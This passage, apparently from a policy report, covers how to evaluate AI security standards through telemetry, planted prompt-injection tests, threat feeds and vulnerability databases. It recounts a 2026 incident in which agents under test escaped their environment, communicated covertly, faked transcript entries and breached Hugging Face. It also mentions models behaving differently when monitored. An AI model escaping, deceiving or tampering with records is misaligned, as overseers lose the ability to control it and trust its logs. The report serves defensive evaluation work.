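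Security took up a larger share of the literature than of the workshop discussion. The report lists detecting deceptive behaviour as the only barrier specific to security monitoring. Some AI systems seem to act differently when monitored, and attendees asked how to tell whether a model is trying to subvert its own monitoring. If a model behaves better under test than in use, tests will make a control look more effective than it is.

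Most of the problems with collecting this telemetry also affect other kinds of monitoring. As mentioned earlier, there is a shortage of validated methods. Logs are also scattered across distributed systems, and security teams may lack the expertise to recognise an attack on an AI system.

These points come from practitioners and authors. The team did not measure how often logs are missing or what share of attacks is detected, and the number of remarks on a topic partly reflects who came to the workshops. The points are best used as a list of things to check in each organisation in the panel.

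### Privacy and cost

The main objection to logging prompts is privacy. People tell AI systems about their debts and illnesses, and a store of these conversations is worth stealing. Removing names may not be enough, because the times and details of an agent's activities can identify its user. MeriTalk reports that participants at NIST's workshop saw a tension between preserving prompts, outputs and tool records for investigators and protecting the private information in them.

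One reply is that an evaluator seldom needs the text. In the email example, the firm can compare the two account fields itself and hand over a count. When an investigation does need the text, the firm can analyse it in house. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, did this after the breach described below. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it analysed its logs on its own hardware with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so the logs never left the company.

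Another response is to publish only aggregates, but aggregates alone are not enough for security. A summary of common patterns of use will not include an attack that occurs once in 10,000 requests. Providers have to keep some text, at least for the requests that triggered an alert, and customers are entitled to know that.

The other objection is cost. Attendees at NIST's workshops complained that comprehensive monitoring is expensive, especially for long agent tasks, and said that customers have little incentive to pay for it. Analysing agent transcripts can also be very expensive. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate the Hugging Face breach, mostly to analyse about 1,300 transcripts at around $300 each. These were exceptionally long, often many millions of tokens (word fragments).

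Firms can cut the cost by storing everything and reading little of it, but they have to choose carefully what to read. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a random sample of 1,000 requests has about a 90 percent chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing no attacks. It is better to read the alerts and a modest random sample of everything else, to check for attacks the detector misses. That sample will still rarely contain an attack, so firms have to measure the detection rate another way.

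### Measure the detection rate with planted attacks

An evaluator can estimate what share of incidents an organisation detects by staging harmless attacks and counting how many it catches. The organisation's own incident records aren't enough to calculate this share, because they leave out the incidents it missed.

1. Create dummy customer accounts with invented data, and give the list to someone outside the security team.
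2. Get permission from management and the firm's lawyers, but do not tell the staff who watch for attacks.
3. Send emails with hidden instructions to reveal a dummy account's details to an address that the evaluator controls. Vary the wording and spread the emails over several weeks.
4. Record which attacks succeed. A blocked attack is evidence about the control, and only a successful one can count towards the detection rate.
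5. Wait for a fixed period, such as 90 days, and count how many of the successful attacks the staff noticed.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 planted attacks succeed. Of these, 120 leave a complete record, 60 set off an alert, and staff recognise 50 as attacks. The detection rate is 25 percent, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The counts at each step show where the other 150 attacks were missed. Better logs might help with the 80 that left no complete record, but not with the 10 that set off an alert that staff dismissed.

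This test is small enough to run on both groups in a study. In the earlier example, adopters noticed half of their incidents and non-adopters a quarter. By the same formula for comparing proportions, about 55 successful test attacks per group would be enough to detect that difference. Each attack should target a different organisation, because 55 tests at one firm would mostly measure that firm. The evaluator should also repeat the test after the standard takes effect.

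The detection rate for planted attacks can be higher or lower than the rate for real ones. It can be higher because real attackers adapt. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) summarised submissions to NIST from companies and research groups on securing agents, and found broad agreement that the leading threat is indirect prompt injection, where the instruction sits in material the agent reads rather than in the user's own message. Some submissions cited adaptive attacks that got past defences more than 90 percent of the time. A detector that knows the usual phrases may catch the evaluator's emails and miss an attacker's, so testers should rewrite some of their attacks until they get through. The planted rate can be lower because dummy customers don't report emptied accounts, so firms that learn of most incidents from their customers will detect a smaller share of planted attacks than of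 real ones.

NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend testing controls with simulated attacks before use and running detection and reporting drills. They advise using AI systems as attackers only where a stray action could not harm critical systems.

### Why most alerts are false

A detector can be accurate and still be wrong in nearly all of its alerts when attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless requests, and one request in 10,000 is an attack. A million requests would include 100 attacks, of which the detector catches 95, and 999,900 harmless requests, of which it flags 9,999. Staff would receive 10,094 alerts, of which 95 are real attacks.

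The general formula for the chance that an alert is right is

P = s × a ÷ [s × a + f × (1 − a)]

where s is the share of attacks caught, f is the share of harmless requests flagged and a is the share of requests that are attacks. Here

P = 0.95 × 0.0001 ÷ (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0094,

or slightly less than 1 in 100. At ten minutes per alert, one person would need about a year of full-time work to go through them all. In practice staff will skim, and the detection rate will end up far below the 95 percent that the vendor advertised.

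Catching the remaining 5 percent of attacks would hardly improve these odds, since the false alarms come from harmless requests. Combining layers works much better. Suppose the firm passes an alert to a person only if the assistant also opened an account other than the sender's, and that this happens in 90 percent of caught attacks but only one in 1,000 false alarms. That leaves about 86 real alerts and 10 false ones, so about nine in ten alerts are real. However, the firm would no longer see attacks that don't involve another account.

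Raw alert counts are almost useless for judging a standard. If a standard halved the number of attacks in this example from 100 to 50, alerts would fall from 10,094 to about 10,047, a drop of about half a percent. A detector update that raised the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 1.01 percent would add about 100 alerts, more than offsetting that drop. Evaluators should count only confirmed attacks and ask each firm to record every change to its detector.

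### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The case is useful because investigators eventually had records from both companies. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that outside forensic specialists helped Hugging Face and that the security firm CrowdStrike worked with OpenAI.

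Hugging Face used its own logs to rebuild a timeline of about 17,600 actions. Dubach reports that the first recovered action dates from 9 July, that the agents reached the company's production systems on 11 July, and that the company cut off their access on 13 July. From the timeline, the company could tell that the agents had gained administrator control over parts of its internal systems. It found no sign that they had altered public models or datasets.

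The logs did not identify who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face knew the intruder was an autonomous AI system but not which model powered it. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and told the police. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If the attacker had been a criminal group, nobody would have come forward, and an incident database would probably still list the model as unknown.

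OpenAI had evidence of trouble before the Hugging Face breach. Its technical report, published on 26 August, covers unexpected communication between agents in May and an outage that agents caused in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Recording an event therefore doesn't count as detecting it until someone recognises what the event means.

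Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August investigating the agents' behaviour in more depth. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, 44 days after Hugging Face cut off access. It draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another and about 1,300 transcripts that include their stated reasoning. METR established from these records that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It also concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how their test was scored, rather than to steal the answers, a motive it could not have identified from network logs.

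METR's method of checking its records for gaps is worth copying. It took a random sample of 100 messages and searched the transcripts for the action that sent each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95 percent of the message activity, but that its transcripts captured only a bit over 90 percent of the activity because most had pieces missing. An evaluator could do the same at an ordinary firm by sampling database lookups from the identity log and checking how many appear in the assistant's own log.

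Other problems came from how OpenAI stored and selected the records. On its first two visits, METR worked with about 285 transcripts. On the third, OpenAI provided a broader set of 1,196, which substantially changed METR's understanding of the incident. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

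METR also found that a little over 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries the agents had deliberately faked. The fakes it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out better ones. It also could not rule out changes to the messages, because agents had gained administrator access to the system storing them by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied them. These findings strongly support keeping logs where the system being monitored cannot reach them.

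The investigators could not read everything themselves, so they gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. METR caught it making errors, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and noticed that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

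Some questions remained open because METR, by agreement with OpenAI, did not examine the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the damage to security, anything after 13 July or OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text, though METR stated that, except where noted, the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions. Companies also revise their reports as their investigations continue. OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services, so anyone who had copied its first version into a dataset would have had to correct it.

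The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to track such incidents systematically, and wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models and the training data. To judge a security standard, the researchers would also need access to the safeguards. METR's work explains what the agents did and much of why, but an evaluator would have to rely on OpenAI's account to learn which controls had been running and which of them failed.

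## Use threat-intelligence feeds

An organisation's telemetry covers only the attacks that reach it. An evaluator also needs to know what attackers are doing elsewhere, because a standard can only help against attacks that people attempt, and the number of attempts can change for reasons unrelated to the standard.

### Incidents can fall without the standard

The threat level is the number of attacks attempted against the exposed population in a year. Suppose each of the 4,000 organisations in the invented example faces two attempts a year on its agents, and 1 percent of attempts cause a harmful incident. That makes about 80 incidents a year, which matches the 2 percent yearly risk used earlier. The government then makes the standard compulsory for all 4,000.

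| Year | Attempts | Share that succeed | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the standard | 8,000 | 1% | 80 |
| After: the standard does nothing, but police break up a large gang | 4,000 | 1% | 40 |
| After: the standard halves the success of attacks, but attempts double | 16,000 | 0.5% | 80 |

An evaluator with only the incident counts would praise the useless standard and dismiss the good one.

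A comparison group solves much of this problem. If half of the organisations adopt the standard and attackers treat both groups alike, a fall in attempts lowers the risk in both groups but leaves the ratio of their risks unchanged. The number of incidents prevented still depends on the threat level. If attempts halve, the risk falls to 1 percent for non-adopters and 0.5 percent for adopters, so the standard prevents 10 incidents a year instead of 20. By the formula given earlier, the study would also need about 4,700 organisations in each group instead of 2,300.

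### From observation to record

Each record in a threat-intelligence feed starts with something someone noticed, such as a malicious file on a customer's machine or an account behaving oddly. An analyst decides whether it was an attack, looks for links to earlier attacks, removes details that would identify the victim and writes the record, which the publisher sends to subscribers. The number of records therefore depends on the number of attacks, but also on how many analysts the publisher employs and what they find interesting.

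*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual contents of threat intelligence: attackers, their methods, the vulnerabilities they use and indicators of compromise. An indicator is a trace that suggests an attack, such as the hash of a malicious file or the internet address of an attacker's server. Attribution, or naming the attacker, is often the least certain part. Hugging Face, for example, did not know whose model had broken in until OpenAI came forward.

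Many publishers use a format called STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), which splits a record into linked objects. For the malicious email in the previous section, one object could hold the sender's address, another the technique (prompt injection) and a third the group responsible, if known. A "sighting" object records how often someone saw an indicator, and when they first and last saw it. An evaluator could start to count attacks if every publisher recorded sightings, but they are optional, and their absence may only mean that nobody looked.

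Shared identifiers are more useful in practice because they let an evaluator match records from different sources. In November 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added ATT&CK terms to its incident form to compare reports more easily, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). ATT&CK is a catalogue of attackers' methods kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. It mostly covers attacks on ordinary computer systems, although MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists new AI-focused techniques in the October release.

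### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS is MITRE's equivalent catalogue for attacks on AI systems. It groups techniques by tactic, which is the attacker's immediate aim, such as stealing data. It also lists mitigations and case studies. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 version had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies.

That version also introduced a maturity level for each technique. "Feasible" means that researchers have made it work, "demonstrated" that it has worked in a security exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident. An evaluator should start with the realized techniques. However, a single incident is enough for a technique to count as realized, so one used once ranks the same as one that criminals use every day.

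The size of the ATLAS catalogue does not indicate how many attacks occur. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project that began in 2024. In it, 16 companies helped MITRE add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. The catalogue grew because people were paid to extend it. The contributors include several large banks and security companies, so the catalogue may reflect their problems better than those of a small firm.

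MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly and sometimes renames entries. In September 2025, for example, "LLM Plugin Compromise" became "AI Agent Tool Invocation". An evaluator should choose one version at the start of a study and reclassify earlier and later attacks under it.

### Developers' misuse reports

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft publish reports on how people abuse their AI services. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. Most of these reports cover people using AI to do harm rather than attacks on AI systems, so an evaluator has to separate the two.

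Two examples clearly belong in a study of AI security. In 2025, Microsoft described a gang that used stolen customer credentials to get into AI services and resell access. In February 2026, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to copy the reasoning of its Gemini model.

A case that Anthropic published in November 2025 is harder to classify. A group that Anthropic judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. The group had to deceive Claude to get its help, but it did not target the organisations' own AI systems. An evaluator should decide how to treat such cases before seeing how many there are.

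The figures in that case describe one campaign that one developer caught, so they are not a success rate. Each developer sees only its own services and chooses what to publish. None of them would see an attacker who runs an open-weight model on private hardware.

### Honeypots

A honeypot is a decoy system that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so nearly every visitor is scanning or attacking. Honeypots can pose as model servers left open to the internet. GreyNoise, a company that tracks internet scanning, recorded 91,403 attack sessions on decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026 (*Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs*, 2026).

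Two internet addresses produced 80,469 of those sessions, or 88 percent, over eleven days starting on 28 December. A count of sessions would show a surge in attacks around the new year, even though the activity could have come from one operator. Counting distinct sources is better, although one attacker can use many addresses.

Honeypots also can't show how often attacks succeed on real systems, because whoever builds the decoy decides what the attacker can do to it. A decoy model server will not receive emails containing hidden instructions, which are the attack that matters for the email assistant.

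### Sharing bodies

The most detailed records may be those that companies share only with each other. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, announced an agreement for such sharing. Its *Progress Update* reports that member firms have exchanged information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, including collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The update does not give the number of records or attacks.

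The forum distinguishes this exchange from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority. In slides for NIST's May 2026 workshop, it stated that it takes no part in mandatory reporting and advised against information-sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger reporting duties. This separation probably makes companies more candid with each other, but it leaves outside evaluators without incident data to count. Evaluators could realistically request quarterly totals by type of attack, with no company named.

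The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI, like those that already serve sectors such as water, finance and health care. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a CISA official, Nick Andersen, said in February 2026 that a draft memo was going through the agencies and that there was no timeline. He also said that the government did not want to duplicate private groups, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The government had announced no launch by November 2026.

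Two other bodies are easy to confuse with the proposed centre. An organisation in Florida launched under the name AI-ISAC in October 2025, according to a press release on EIN Presswire. GOLD EAGLE, which the White House launched in July 2026, coordinates efforts to find and fix vulnerabilities, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

Legal changes could also distort the data. A 2015 US law gives companies some protection from liability when they share threat indicators, but it is due to expire on 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that a bill passed by the House would extend it through 2035. If the law lapsed during a study, companies might share less, and the number of records could fall even if attacks did not.

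### Which AI records are usable

Krawczyk and colleagues at the telecoms company Orange in Poland reviewed the public sources that could feed threat intelligence for AI. They graded the sources after searching academic databases and reading the papers they found. They did not test any source against known attacks, so their grades are informed opinions.

They rate ATLAS and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI, as the most mature and reliable sources. Records of malicious models are reliable in some cases, but there are very few. Their examples include four file hashes from two Hugging Face accounts and four internet addresses connected with another user's models. One address was last seen in an attack in December 2019 and another in October 2022, and the other two have no dates. An internet address can change owners over several years, so a firm that found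 one of these in its 2026 logs would learn very little.

File hashes don't go out of date in this way, but changing a single byte of a malicious model file gives it a new hash. Krawczyk and colleagues suggest similarity hashing, which gives similar files similar codes, so a slightly altered copy would still match. Analysts already use similarity hashing on ordinary malware. They leave designing and testing AI-specific indicators to future work.

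Many collections of prompt injections exist, but their quality varies. The paper sorts 11 of them, following an evaluation by the security company HiddenLayer, and recommends four, advises caution with two and does not recommend the other five. One of those five has 602,000 samples but no labels to separate attacks from harmless text. Even the recommended collections are material for testing detectors, and an evaluator can't treat them as a sample of what criminals send. They could supply some of the wording for the planted attacks described earlier.

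### Checking a standard against the attacks in use

Threat-intelligence feeds are good evidence of whether a standard addresses real attacks. An evaluator can list the realized techniques in ATLAS, add methods from misuse reports and honeypots, and check whether the standard has a provision that would hinder each one. The evaluator also needs the date each technique first appeared, because a standard's writers could not have known about techniques that appeared after it was written.

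A standard can still cover a technique that its writers had never heard of. In September 2025, MITRE added "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation", in which an attacker gets an agent to leak data through its own tools. ETSI's principles, published five months earlier, require giving an AI system only the permissions it needs, which would limit what the email assistant could leak this way. General provisions like this one probably stay useful longer than a list of known attacks, though they are harder to audit.

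The number of attack techniques a standard covers can be a misleading measure of its protection, because feeds rarely show how common each technique is. Suppose a standard has provisions against nine of ten techniques used in real attacks, but the tenth accounts for 60 percent of attacks. The standard could stop at most 40 percent of attacks. The evaluator would need telemetry from the panel to estimate each technique's share of attacks.

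Some techniques also matter more because many attacks depend on them. When MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw, an open-source agent, it mapped the attacks to ATLAS and looked for these "chokepoint" techniques. A control that blocks one of them may stop more attacks than several controls that each block an optional step.

### What feeds leave out

Threat-intelligence feeds don't provide the totals needed to calculate attack rates. A feed may list 50 attacks on AI agents without showing how many agents there were, how many other attacks people attempted or how many of those failed. Dividing the 50 by a survey's estimate of AI users would not produce an attack rate, because nobody knows what share of attacks the publisher saw.

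Publishers also leave out attacks they know about. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that AI companies often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months afterwards, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. The task force discussed how to get operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Operators would fear these consequences most after the most damaging attacks, so the missing attacks may be more serious than the published ones.

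### Testing a feed

Before relying on a feed, an evaluator should check its coverage, delay, accuracy and overlap with other feeds.

To check coverage, the evaluator needs a list of real attacks from a source other than the feed. If the panel's organisations confirmed 50 attacks last year and the feed contains 10 of them, its coverage of that group is 20 percent. The delay is the time between each attack and its appearance in the feed. With a typical delay of four months, a count made in January would miss most attacks from the previous autumn. To check accuracy, the evaluator can draw a random sample of records and ask an analyst to look for independent evidence that each one describes a real attack.

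Overlap is the share of one feed's records that also appear in another. The best-known studies of overlap cover ordinary cybersecurity and are several years old. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight of file hashes, some public and some commercial. It found serious limitations in the feeds after measuring their coverage, accuracy and delay, and how much each added to the others.

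*A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared the indicators in two leading vendors' expensive commercial feeds with each other and with four large open feeds, and found almost no overlap. Even for the 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track, the average overlap was only 2.5 to 4.0 percent. When both vendors listed an indicator, one listed it on average a month after the other.

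These numbers may not hold for AI, but they are a reason for caution about using one feed as a measure of attacks. Each vendor may have seen only a small part of a very large number of attacks, or the vendors may have had different customers and different ideas of what to record. Either way, adding a second feed halfway through a study could nearly double the number of recorded indicators without any change in attacks, so the study should use the same feeds throughout.

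Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid feeds. They cared most about saving analysts' time and less about poor coverage. Those priorities are sensible for a company choosing a feed, but a feed that is popular for this reason may be a poor source of statistics.

### Measuring the threat level

Published feeds can't provide the threat level, so the evaluator has to measure it. One way is to run honeypots from the start of the baseline year, keeping their number, appearance and location the same. For the email assistant, these would be decoy assistants with published email addresses and invented customer accounts. The evaluator should exclude traffic from known research scanners, such as the daily probes that Xu and colleagues sent to Ollama servers.

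If 100 decoys each receive two attacks in an ordinary year, the total is 200, and chance alone would typically move it by about 14, so a halving of the threat would be obvious. The total would vary more if attacks arrived in campaigns, so the evaluator should also report an estimate of the number of separate campaigns.

The panel's own logs are a second measure because they include confirmed attacks that a control blocked. The evaluator should adjust the attack counts for changes in detection or use logs from organisations whose logging did not change.

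Dividing incidents by attempts then corrects the mistake in the first example. Where the police broke up the gang, 40 of 4,000 attempts succeeded, so the success rate was still 1 percent and the standard had no effect. Where attacks doubled, 80 of 16,000 attempts succeeded, so the standard halved the success rate to 0.5 percent. Decoys only need to show the proportion by which attempts rose or fell, because the evaluator can apply it to the real organisations.

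This works only if attacks on decoys and on real organisations follow the same trend. Decoys mostly attract attackers who attack indiscriminately, so decoy data would not show a rise in attacks on chosen targets, such as large banks. Attackers may also become more skilful, in which case more attempts would succeed even if the standard had made systems safer. Repeating the same planted attacks each year helps with this second problem, because their difficulty does not change. If the planted attacks fail more often after the standard takes effect while real attacks succeed more often, the controls have probably improved but the attackers have improved faster.

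## Use vulnerability databases

Every year, public databases list tens of thousands of new weaknesses that attackers could exploit. The records are free and go back more than two decades, but they describe products and not the organisations that use them, so they can't show on their own how secure those organisations are.

### One flaw from discovery to the KEV catalogue

Langflow is an open-source program for building AI agents. Early in 2025, the security firm Horizon3.ai found that anyone who could reach a Langflow server could run their own code on it without logging in. An attacker could use this to take over the server and whatever its agents had access to.

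Horizon3.ai told the developers privately so that they could fix the flaw before attackers learned of it, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The developers fixed it in version 1.3.0, released at the end of March. Until then, no public database listed the flaw, although Langflow servers everywhere had it.

On 7 April the flaw entered the CVE system as CVE-2025-3248. The CVE programme authorises software makers, security firms and other bodies to assign these identifiers. A CVE record names the product, describes the flaw and usually gives the affected versions. An evaluator can use the identifier to match a firm's scan results to the developer's announcement.

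An evaluator can next check the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs. According to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), the NVD copies each new CVE record automatically within about an hour. Analysts then "enrich" it with a severity score (9.8 out of 10 for the Langflow flaw), the type of weakness, references and a machine-readable list of affected products. The product list takes most of their time, and it is the part an evaluator needs most because software can compare it with an organisation's inventory.

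On 5 May, CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers have used. Federal civilian agencies then had a deadline to fix it. According to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026), CISA dropped fixed deadlines in June 2026 and now wants organisations to start with exploited flaws and internet-facing machines.

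An evaluator can learn from the three databases which versions have the flaw, how bad it could be and that someone has exploited it. The databases don't record how many organisations ran Langflow, how many upgraded or how many suffered a breach. If a security standard had made every adopter upgrade in April, the flaw's entries would be the same.

### Severity and predicted exploitation

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) converts answers to eight questions about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. Four questions concern how easy the attack is: whether it works over the internet (V), whether it depends on conditions the attacker can't control (K), whether it requires an account (P) and whether a user has to do something (U). Three concern the possible damage to the confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) of the system. The last asks whether the damage can spread to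 other components. In version 3.1, each answer has a fixed value, and for a flaw that stays within one component

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × V × K × P × U

The score is the sum of impact and exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. The Langflow flaw gets the worst value for every variable in the formulas. C, I and A are each 0.56, so impact is 5.87. V, P and U are each 0.85 and K is 0.77, so exploitability is 3.89. The sum is 9.76, so the score is 9.8.

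A prompt injection against the email assistant described earlier is harder to score. If it can leak customer records but not alter anything, C is 0.56 and the other two damage values are 0. Anyone can send the email, and no employee has to open it. The scorer has to decide whether an attack that succeeds on 2 percent of attempts depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. If it doesn't, the score is 7.5, which CVSS labels "high". If it does, K drops to 0.44 and the score is 5.9, or "medium". Both answers are defensible, and CVSS has no field for the 2 percent success rate.

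Scorers also disagree about ordinary software. The inspector general's office had three cybersecurity specialists score a random sample of 69 flaws, with two specialists scoring each flaw. The two gave identical answers for only 8 flaws (12 percent). Their scores probably agreed somewhat better, since answers that differ on one question can still produce similar totals. NIST replied that its own analysts get several months of training and that it double-checks every score.

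Even if CVSS scores were perfectly consistent, they would describe what a flaw could do to an affected system, not the harm it causes. A flaw in a program with 12 users can therefore score the same as one in a program used by thousands of hospitals. CVSS has optional metrics for current threats and an organisation's own circumstances, but public databases normally show only the base score. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, advises security teams to also consider exploitation data, the exposure of their systems and the effect on their business.

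The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, updates the estimates daily with a statistical model trained on past exploitation activity. If 1,000 flaws each have an EPSS score of 2 percent, about 20 of them should see at least one exploitation attempt within 30 days. But EPSS does not distinguish a single failed attempt from a theft from a thousand firms. It also covers only flaws that have a CVE identifier, which excludes most prompt injections.

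### Where AI weaknesses fit badly

The Langflow flaw was in ordinary code, with faulty versions, a fixed version, and an attack that worked reliably. A prompt injection may have none of these. Developers train language models to follow instructions in the text they read, so every version is affected to some degree. If a new filter cuts an attack's success rate from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, it is unclear whether that counts as a fix. Customers may not know which version they had if a provider updates a hosted model without announcing it.

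AI flaws are also hard to count. CVE's rules generally assign a separate identifier to each flaw that developers can fix independently. Without a definite fix, a thousand wordings of the same prompt injection could count as one flaw or a thousand. It may also be unclear whether a flaw in a bank's assistant belongs to the bank or to the company whose model it runs on.

AI vendors cite several of these difficulties when they refuse reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined AI vendors' policies on which flaws outside researchers should report. Eight vendors excluded some AI flaws because nobody had shown a security effect, seven because the model was behaving as expected, five because the flaw was not reproducible and two because they could not patch it. OpenAI, for example, wrote that model security issues are not standalone vulnerabilities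 that it can fix directly.

The argument for giving such flaws CVE identifiers is that their consequences matter more than their mechanism. A command that leaks customers' data harms them just as much whether the attacker wrote it in English or in a database language. Identifiers would also let researchers, vendors and evaluators track the same weakness across products. Some of these flaws already have identifiers, including one in the AI coding tool Cursor that let a prompt injection make its agent run an attacker's code. Cursor has since patched it.

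Opponents can reply that a CVE record is mainly useful for identifying what to patch. A record with no faulty version and no fix gives a security team nothing to do and adds to the workload of an already overloaded system. Some records would also be wrong within weeks, because changes to a model can make an attack stop working or work better.

The main disagreement is whether an identifier's purpose is to direct repairs or to provide a common name. Treating the application and the model separately resolves much of it. If a commercial email assistant can open every customer's account, that is a flaw in the application, with faulty versions and a possible fix, and it should get a CVE. The model's general tendency to obey text it reads is better described as an attack technique, as it already is in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. Piao and colleagues' results suggest that many vendors draw a similar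 line. Policies that mentioned flaws in terms of a broken security goal, such as access to another customer's data, accepted them 91 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for prompt injection and 27 percent for jailbreaks.

But an organisation that builds an assistant for its own use has little reason to request a CVE, whatever the outcome of this debate. The CVE system will therefore include few of the weaknesses that matter most for the panel's AI agents, and an evaluator will need the planted attacks described earlier to find them.

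### Where people can report AI flaws

A database can contain only the flaws that people have a way to report. Piao and colleagues looked for the reporting policies of 264 vendors, drawn from the research company Gartner's product lists in nine AI-related categories. They checked each vendor's website, bug bounty platforms (which pay researchers for reporting flaws) and search engines. Of the vendors, 36 percent had no public channel for reports. About 40 percent offered rewards, 16 percent accepted reports without paying, and most of the rest gave only a contact address.

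Only 48 vendors (18 percent) mentioned AI flaws in their policies, though the share was 48 percent among companies that provide models. The researchers coded these 48 policies by hand and used archived web pages to trace changes since 2018. Two of them coded a sample independently to check that they agreed.

They also compared the policies with research papers and with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved 47 of the vendors. Vendors were usually later than researchers. In 2016, academics published the first attack that copies a model through its public interface. Google and Microsoft were the first vendors to state that they accepted reports of it, in 2023. The gap was much shorter for prompt injection, which Asana listed as early as 2020.

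Policies and papers concentrated on technical attacks, while discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 percent of the incidents. Vendors may still be focusing on the right problems, because the incident database relies heavily on news reports, and journalists are more likely to hear about a chatbot's offensive answer than a quietly fixed security flaw. A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may also accept AI flaws under its general rules, as Cursor did. The 18 percent figure therefore counts only vendors that invite reports of AI flaws, and probably understates how many would act on one.

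The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) accepts reports about any vendor's system. The non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance runs it and sorts entries under security, ethics and performance. An evaluator should use only the security entries and, as with ATLAS, separate researchers' demonstrations from real attacks. The number of entries depends on who chooses to submit reports.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed AVID and 11 other reporting systems and found that they ask for very different information. OpenAI's form on the platform Bugcrowd has 7 fields and MITRE's has 53. Only 3 of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, and 8 share reports with other organisations. Researchers who find a flaw that affects several companies' models often have to fill in a separate form for each company.

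FLARE-AI is the team's attempt to replace this with one form. It begins with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The answers to the first two questions determine whether the form treats the report as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard, and which further questions appear. If the answer to the third is yes, the form stops the submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing such material can be illegal. Only 6 of up to 30 fields are required. The reporter can then send the report to several developers and databases at once.

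Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Security researchers in the group used early versions of FLARE-AI to report real flaws they had found. These sessions led to fixes such as clearer terms and an "unknown" option. The team has not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

If many people adopt the form, counting reports will be harder, because one report could appear in five databases and FLARE-AI by default keeps no central copy. The sample report in the paper has a unique identifier, though, so an evaluator could remove duplicates if the databases kept the identifier.

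### The state of the records in 2026

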